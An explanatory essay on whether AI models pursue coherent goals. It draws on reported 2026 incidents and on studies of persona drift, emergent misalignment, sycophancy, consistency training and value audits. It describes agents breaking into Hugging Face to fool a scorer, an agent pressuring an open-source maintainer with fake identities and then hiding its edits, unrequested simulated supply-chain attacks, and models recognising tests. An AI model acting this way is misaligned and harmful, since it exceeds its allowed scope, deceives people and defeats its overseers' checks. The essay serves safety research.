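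According to OpenAI, an internal research model drove most of the attack, and the models were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack and that the agents had also got into other companies' systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed published account of the agents' goals.

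About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents soon worked out the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

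The agents therefore kept to an aim for a long time and as a group, even though the plan rested on a mistake. One agent with a large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents near the end of their runs wrote up their findings so that others could continue the work.

METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

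| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

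The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general matter most for premise 3. They were working on different targets but wanted the same means, often before they could say exactly how they would use them. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but it is weaker than what Bostrom described because the agents all wanted to pass the same benchmark, so their final goals were nearly the same.

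Self-preservation was less common. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an agent that expects to lose anyway has no reason to keep itself running. But some agents may have begun to care about the group's success as well as their own score. Another agent removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high. So the agents' aims differed somewhat, even within one attack.

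The agents' scruples were also uneven. Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but nearly all of them carried on. One explained: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another saw the activity as malicious and declined to take part. A third vetoed a plan to send a polite email to a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulating a person to gain access, though METR thinks it likely that this agent joined the break-in. If it did, it doesn't seem to have been applying one settled ranking of outcomes.

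When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. This is weaker evidence of a uniform aim than it would be if the runs had been independent. The agents were reading the same messages, many had the same kind of impossible task, and about 95% of those involved were copies of one model. The 90% figure also excludes agents that never found the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and nobody knows what the others would have done if they had read the messages.

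Once agents in separate runs could read one another's messages on the message board, they came to share an aim. Hundreds of them failed in the same direction, so their failures could not cancel out. The failures might have scattered if OpenAI had managed to keep the agents apart.

### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, something similar happened on a smaller scale at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models on a challenge to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the agents with internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

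Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The agent also left material for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it.

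Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it kept looking for a way to finish the challenge, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed, and says that Sol took its two actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

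The actions were clustered in fewer runs than chance would predict. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random across its 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one, but only nine did. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent, which followed a long plan in which each step served the next. That agent was coherent within its run, even though the model wasn't coherent across runs.

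### Different rates in different settings

AISI then built a simulation to measure this kind of behaviour safely. In September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, carried out supply-chain attacks in the simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for them, and the targets were out of scope. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, both without OpenAI's filters against hacking.

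These percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although the actual counts could be larger. With 48 runs each, the 95% intervals would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol. There would then probably be a real difference between the models, but its size would be uncertain.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models rank the other way round. OpenAI's system card, its published document on the model's safety, says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's checks raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. Socket adds that,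 in the independent tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without getting it.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found that every model it tested in its ordinary cybersecurity evaluations, including Sol, cheated at least some of the time. Cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal.

| Setting | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other model |
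| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity evaluations | Attempted cheating | 12.6% of tests | – |
| 122 runs with internet access | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Supply-chain simulation | Completed an unrequested attack | 6.3% of runs | Astra: 29.2% of runs |
| Simulated coding tasks | Serious flag | 0.13 per 100 tasks | Astra: 0.06 per 100 tasks |

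Astra was about half as likely as Sol to cause a serious problem in everyday coding, but more than four times as likely to complete an attack in AISI's simulation. No single number describes how well either model respects limits, just as no single ranking described Llama's politics when researchers had it answer as different politicians. The difference between the agents' results in the two settings is easier to explain than the variation in Llama's answers, because a hard hacking challenge gives an agent both the idea of attacking and a reason to do it, while a routine coding task gives it neither.

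A rate of 29.2% could come from a model that adopts a harmful aim at random in about three runs out of ten, or from one that always aims to finish the challenge and attacks when it gets stuck and happens to think of that route. On easier tasks, the second model should almost never attack, while the first model's rate should stay about the same. AISI's earlier runs are a crude version of this test, with mixed results, since the faulty prompts made the task look impossible but didn't account for all the bad behaviour. Overall, the records fit the second model better because the agents' reasoning keeps returning to the challenge and the score.

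Neither model would need a lasting goal that every copy shares. If every run had the same opportunity and pursued a goal that an attack served, the attack rate should be much closer to 100%. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, variance would make up 71% of Astra's error in the simulation, which counts as fairly incoherent. But the agent still completed an entire unrequested attack in about three runs out of ten, and a single such attack can do serious harm.

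OpenAI has since held back a model over this kind of inconsistency. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The test details aren't public, so we can't tell whether the failures had anything in common. The decision is also an example of developers putting coherence pressure on models, in this case to stay within their operators' limits every time.

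### What incident records can't settle

The records are a skewed sample. AISI investigated because its security team noticed unusual traffic, and METR looked only at agents that had used the message board. But AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs, so its count includes the runs in which nothing happened.

The conditions were also unusual, since these were hacking tasks, often very hard or impossible, with filters switched off. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and its published rates shouldn't be applied to an agent that books flights. But an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings either, as OpenAI accepted in a note of 9 September.

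The evidence is weakest on the agents' motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. In August, after people had read more of the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The earlier account had some basis, since 89 of the 100 agents had shown some interest in solutions or other agents' records, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

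METR also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. Even a transcript without falsified entries shows only what a model wrote before it acted, which may not be what caused the action.

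AISI also can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that knowingly deceives a stranger to finish a task could send the same messages as one that thinks the stranger is fictional, but their aims are different.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and it covered neither question in its six days at OpenAI.

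## Experiments on shifting a model's values by conversation, framing and training

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came to share an aim partly by reading one another's messages. If context can change what a model pursues this much, inconsistency is itself a risk, as well as a reason to doubt the coherence argument. A long conversation, a small batch of new training data or another party's choice of words could change what the model does.

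### What long conversations do

Developers train a language model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual move away from that character, or from one an operator has assigned, as a conversation goes on.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death. They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, each model answered 14 questionnaires, which had 40 scales in total for traits such as extraversion and empathy. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with eight billion parameters, showed no significant change on 23 scales, compared with seven for the largest, with 405 billion, and five for GPT-4o.

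The small models' stability is less impressive than it looks, because they often declined to discuss personal matters, explaining that they were AIs, while the larger models invented life stories and built on them. The scoring may also favour erratic models, since a scale counts as stable whenever the test finds no significant change, and noisy answers make a change harder to detect. Assigning a personality made the largest Llama more stable, with 10 or 16 scales holding steady depending on the type of personality, but made little difference to GPT-4o.

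*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The team told three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. For each model, they then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

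The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near their default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, a user said their family was worried about them, and Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality."

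The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said. "Drift" may therefore be the wrong word, since it suggests that the movement builds up. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. In a conversation that began by casting Qwen as an unethical character, several ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range. It then refused a harmful request in half of the attempts, after consistently complying with earlier ones. A conversation can still keep a model far from its default, since people tend to stay on one subject.

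Leaving the default assistant persona doesn't automatically make a model harmful. Position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn, but the role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h at selected layers of the network while the model is running:

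h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The team tested only open models well below the frontier, with Qwen's reasoning switched off, and simulated the users.

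Short coding conversations may also make models look more stable than they are. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift during long software-writing sessions across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly moved. Condensing the session's history, as agents do when they run out of context, did not reliably reset the drift. But the drift was concentrated in questions sensitive to identity and tone, and answers to factual questions barely changed. A change in how an agent talks doesn't necessarily mean its preferences have changed.

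A model can also lose an assigned character all at once. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a long-running agent that stopped speaking as its character when the persona description dropped out of the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. This happened even though the conversation still contained plenty of information about the persona. One explanation, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses, is that the default assistant is itself an underspecified fictional character. Training fills it in with patterns from many sources, so a model may have no settled personality to hold on to.

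### A little further training

Training can change a model much more lastingly than conversation can. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models that behaved well, training them further on the narrow task of writing code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and some generated statements that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

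*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on nearly identical code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. So the models' behaviour had changed because of what the code implied about whoever would write it, not because of the code itself.

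*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a general account from results like this. In this account, a model first learns to imitate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each further training example makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would have produced it. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more malicious in general. The same reasoning would also explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

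This account suggests that fine-tuning produces a new and fairly coherent character, and some evidence from inside models supports it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects moves a model along the same small set of directions in its activations, and that these directions exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model trained on no bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse, which makes sense if each subject is further evidence about one character.

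But some of the effect may be general damage. *Position* (2026) reports fine-tuning models on odd but harmless data that expressed unusual tastes in art or a fondness for toilet humour. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in a separate study that used explicitly bad code. A misalignment rate of about 5% therefore doesn't show that a model has acquired a villain's character. Higher rates are harder to dismiss. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the rate in Llama 3.3 70B from zero to 40.7%. These comparisons are rough because the rates come from different models and, in some cases, different questions.

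The results look least like a single character when researchers ask the models about themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the replies. They also showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled.

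| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned AI as more like itself | Questions with at least one harmful reply in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky finance, extreme sports and bad medical advice (three models) | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All the models behave about equally badly, but the first three say so when describing themselves and the others describe themselves as well-behaved. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful replies next to an alternative, it picked its own as the one it would be more likely to write only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless replies. Preliminary tests also suggested that harmful behaviour and self-description correspond to nearly unrelated directions inside each model, so fine-tuning can shift one without much affecting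 the other.

The last column also makes the models look more uniformly harmful than they are. If each reply had an independent 21% chance of being harmful, about 90% of questions would produce at least one harmful reply in ten attempts. The chance surely varies between questions, but the team found that in every model, fewer questions produced a harmful reply in one attempt than in ten.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to play any character consistently. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and made control versions using secure code. Each model then answered a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, ten times per item. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning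 on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

The models' repeated answers also became less stable. The team's measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself. The two groups differed more in how far their answers varied. After secure code, most of the answers that varied did so by a single point on the scale, while after insecure code they more often varied by two points or more. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so the instability wasn't just part of a general breakdown.

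However, Costa and Vicente asked their models to play other people, and a model could become worse at playing roles while still having a consistently bad character of its own. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning makes some characters the model could already imitate more likely to appear, and that which parts of those characters appear depends on the data and the question. This explanation fits the results better than either a new coherent agent or random damage. These experiments score individual replies, so they don't show whether such a model would pursue one harmful aim through a long task, which is the case that matters most for premise 3.

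The practical danger doesn't depend on settling this. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own records, and examples that look merely careless could imply something worse about whoever wrote them. Training on them could then change the model's values on subjects the data doesn't cover.

### Wording chosen by someone else

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view whether or not it is right. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) measured it by adding to exam questions a line in which the user favours a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model from 2024, avoided the user's answer only 49% of the time. It gets many of these questions wrong even without the added line, so some of the agreement is coincidence.

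Larger models also change their answers when someone argues with them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models argue with each other for up to ten rounds about safety questions and moral dilemmas. Before and after the arguments, the researchers asked each model for its view and gave it a task where its actions implied a view. For example, picking a vegan restaurant counted as support for veganism. The table shows how often the stated view or the action changed.

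| Model | View, after two-sided debate | Action, after two-sided debate | View, after one-sided persuasion | Action, after one-sided persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

These figures overstate how easily models change their views in general, because the researchers picked safety questions on which the models already disagreed. Changing one's view after hearing a good argument is also not a defect. But the type of persuasion made surprisingly little difference to how often GPT-5 changed its view. It did so 72.7% of the time when the persuader relied on information, and between 60.8% and 65.7% when the persuader appealed to values, social norms, empathy or the opinions of prominent people. If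 GPT-5 were changing its view mainly because of evidence, one would expect a bigger gap.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated views, so checking only the views would have underestimated the effect. In tests with longer conversations, stated views changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. Models also shifted when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions and its actions in 23.3% of tasks.

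These results matter more when the person choosing the words has something to gain. Suppose a bakery uses an agent to choose its flour supplier for the year. The current supplier asks $10,000, and a rival offers the same flour and service for $9,600. The agent should always pick the rival, but suppose it renews with the current supplier 35% of the time, averaged over all the ways that supplier might phrase its offer. The standard deviation of that rate across phrasings is 10 percentage points.

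If the supplier doesn't choose its wording to influence the model, the pushes cancel out over many customers. But the supplier can run the same model, try 20 phrasings and send the best one. The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the renewal rate rises to about 54%. The bakery pays about $75 more on average (0.187 × $400). If 10,000 businesses use the same agent, they lose about $750,000 a year in total, though each business sees only its own decision, which looks plausible.

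The figures are invented, but the mechanism doesn't require a cycle of trades, as the money pump by rewording does, so keeping a record of its trades doesn't protect an agent. The agent doesn't need to have bad values either. Human buyers are also sensitive to wording, but a phrase that works on one may fail on the next, while copies of one model are sensitive to the same phrases. As with the delivery contracts, converting every offer into one standard form would solve the bakery's problem, but it would help less with choices where most of the information is in the description, such as hiring a lawyer or choosing a school.

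### Training a model to ignore the wording

The obvious remedy is to train models to be consistent. Irpan and colleagues tested two ways to do this, both using pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is clean, such as a plain exam question, and the other adds something misleading to it, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

In the simpler method, the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers train it to give the same answer to the altered one. The other method trains the model's activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean prompt. Nobody has to write the target answers, because the model generates them, and if the developer changes its policy, the team can replace them with answers from the updated model.

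Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally without lowering exam scores. They differed more on manipulative prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the answer-matching method cut the success rate of such prompts on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Averaged over two test sets, it answered 75.5% of those, compared with 88.3% under the activation method, which stopped far fewer manipulative prompts. The test requests were deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals.

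This training makes a model's answers agree across particular pairs of prompts, but it doesn't give the model a consistent ranking of outcomes. Neither the training nor the axioms of rational choice determine which differences between prompts are irrelevant, so someone has to decide.

The method also copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model's original behaviour was safe, and they warn that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned seven open models of up to 70 billion parameters to create 108 models with deliberate faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to them.

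The results depended on the fault. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in about 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in about 75%. Under every method, sycophancy got worse more often than it improved, with improvement in 12% to 42% of runs. These figures count runs, so they don't show how large the changes were. The team's explanation is that training for agreement weakens faults that appear only under some wordings and strengthens faults that are already stable.

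Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bad and the method picks the best-scoring of three. If bad answers always score higher, the chosen answer is bad whenever at least one of the three is, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. If they always score lower, the chosen answer is bad only when all three are, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Selection can therefore more than double a fault or nearly remove it. In practice, selection seems to have caused only part of the change, since training a model on its own outputs without any selection produced much of the improvement on the less stable faults.

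The two teams got opposite results on sycophancy, probably because they started with different kinds of models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that mostly behaved well on clean prompts, while Africa and Mani used models that had been deliberately trained to have a fault. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model it has can't predict which result it will get.

### Whether to want a coherent model

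There is a good case that people can trust an agent only if it is coherent. Nobody can check every decision an agent makes, so people check some and assume the rest will be similar. That assumption fails if the agent's values change when a customer becomes upset or a supplier rewrites an email. Lu and colleagues make a similar argument when they call for training that anchors models more deeply to a coherent persona. Irpan and colleagues think some alignment problems are better viewed as problems of consistency than of finding the ideal answer.

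Africa and Mani reply that a model can be consistently deceptive as easily as consistently helpful. Making a model's preferences consistent would also remove the inconsistency that Goldstein hopes people could exploit in a rogue AI.

Coherent models may also be harder to correct. Current models are malleable enough that bad data can spoil them, but this also lets developers repair them. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned three of their misaligned models on 600 further examples in which the assistant denied being conscious. The models then gave fewer harmful replies, although the data had nothing to do with harm. In Llama 3.3 70B, pushing the activations toward honesty cut the misaligned rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. A model that kept its values through every change of context might also keep them through attempts to correct it, as Omohundro's chess robot would.

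Part of this conflict goes away if we specify who should be able to change the model. A bakery needs an agent that suppliers can't sway, and it loses nothing if the agent's developer can still retrain it. Consistency training of the kind Irpan and colleagues used aims to make a model resist being swayed by prompts, while a developer corrects a model by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model could in principle resist pressure from prompts and still be open to retraining.

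An experiment could test whether real models keep the two apart. A team could give two copies of a model the same fault, put one through consistency training, and then count how many corrective examples each copy needs before the fault disappears. If the consistent copy needs many more, developers should be sure of a model's values before making those values consistent, because a mistake would then be hard to undo.

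## What an audit of a model's values can establish

Developers need to know what a model's values are before they make them consistent. A value audit is meant to establish which values a model will act on. Auditors ask questions or set up scenarios, record what the model does, and infer how it will behave in use. The inference holds only if the model's behaviour in the framings they tested predicts its behaviour in the ones they didn't. Khan and colleagues, who found that small changes of method can reverse conclusions about models' cultural values, divide this assumption into stability and extrapolability. Stability means that a result doesn't depend on how the auditor presents the question, and extrapolability means that a model's values on a few issues predict its values on others.

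### How many framings are enough

Suppose a harmful disposition appears in 1 of every 200 framings. An audit of n randomly chosen framings misses it with probability 0.995ⁿ.

| Framings tested | Chance of missing the disposition |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 78% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 600 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

An audit that finds no failures in 600 framings is weak reassurance, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.5%. At 0.5%, the disposition would appear about 500 times a day in 100,000 daily sessions with the same mix of framings. To be equally confident of less than one case a day, auditors would need to test about 300,000 framings without a failure.

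Paraphrases of a question don't count as separate framings if the failure depends on the question's subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions but treats the question as the unit in its statistics, because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. If an audit's 600 prompts are 100 questions in six wordings each, its chance of missing a disposition that depends on the subject is 61%, not 5%.

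Auditors can get more out of each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test query, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful reply, even if it had not done so. The chance of at least one harmful reply to n queries is then

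1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p, and the highest p rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The logarithm of p has shrunk in magnitude by a third, and under the team's method it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast p is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

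Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are rough, but much better than taking a test with no failures to mean zero risk. The method works best when auditors can see the model's word probabilities, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones.

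### When the tests cover the wrong framings

If that assumption fails, a larger sample doesn't help. For example, if a disposition appears only in sessions longer than 500 steps and no test runs for more than 50, the audit will miss it whether it covers 600 framings or six million.

Kaplan's main experiment shows this happening with an ordinary setting. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest, accepting human oversight and harmful requests looked the same whether the training advice was entirely correct or three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Its internal activations also shifted steadily, so the change was already present when reasoning was on.

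A model could pass an audit in its default configuration and then misbehave when an operator shortens or disables its reasoning, as operators often do to save time and money. Kaplan found that the tested model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so the model wasn't hiding bad intentions there. The evidence comes from a single nine-billion-parameter reasoning model given deliberately harmful training, but auditors can easily test models with reasoning on and off.

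Frontier models' behavior also depends on the setting. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding simulation but worse in AISI's hacking simulation, so an auditor who had run only one simulation would have been wrong about which model did better in the other.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests always differ from deployment in at least one way, because in a test the model is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour depends on context and differs between the situations auditors can observe and those they can't.

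Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of the sessions it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests, auditors will measure a harm rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real use will be 0.9%. A larger audit would measure the 0.2% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 0.9%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published the best-known measurement in September 2025. During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training did not include alignment tests.

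Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog. This kind of reasoning stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the training run, so the model hadn't simply begun to treat every test as an alignment test. But broader reasoning about graders and monitoring increased on both capability and alignment tests, and it also increased in newer training runs.

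Recognising a test didn't reliably make the model behave better. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed high during the run, and its written reasoning didn't show why. In one scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in the run to 2.7% for the released o3, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its bad ones.

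Other developers' models show a similar rise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over training. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, Claude Opus 4.5 ended at a similar level despite a different training procedure. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The decision was reasonable, and it is a bad sign for audits generally.

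A model may recognise more tests than it mentions, so Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models it covers, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activations.

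A model that can tell a test from real use doesn't necessarily act on the difference. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and in his own experiments the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much drift as the others. Apollo Research and OpenAI, however, found that such remarks did influence how often o3 misbehaved. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a simulation because it knows that nothing there has consequences. An auditor who sees only the test therefore can't tell how much the model's awareness distorts the result, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

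### Bad results and good results

If sensitivity to wording discredits tests that find bad values in a model, it equally discredits tests that find good ones. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values lives unequally by country and that larger models are more averse to having their values changed. A sceptic can reply that another wording might have produced another answer. But GPT-4o's "No preference" answers also came from one particular format, as does every refusal that a developer counts as evidence of safety. A sceptic who dismisses the alarming findings because of their wording can't then cite the reassuring ones as evidence that models are safe.

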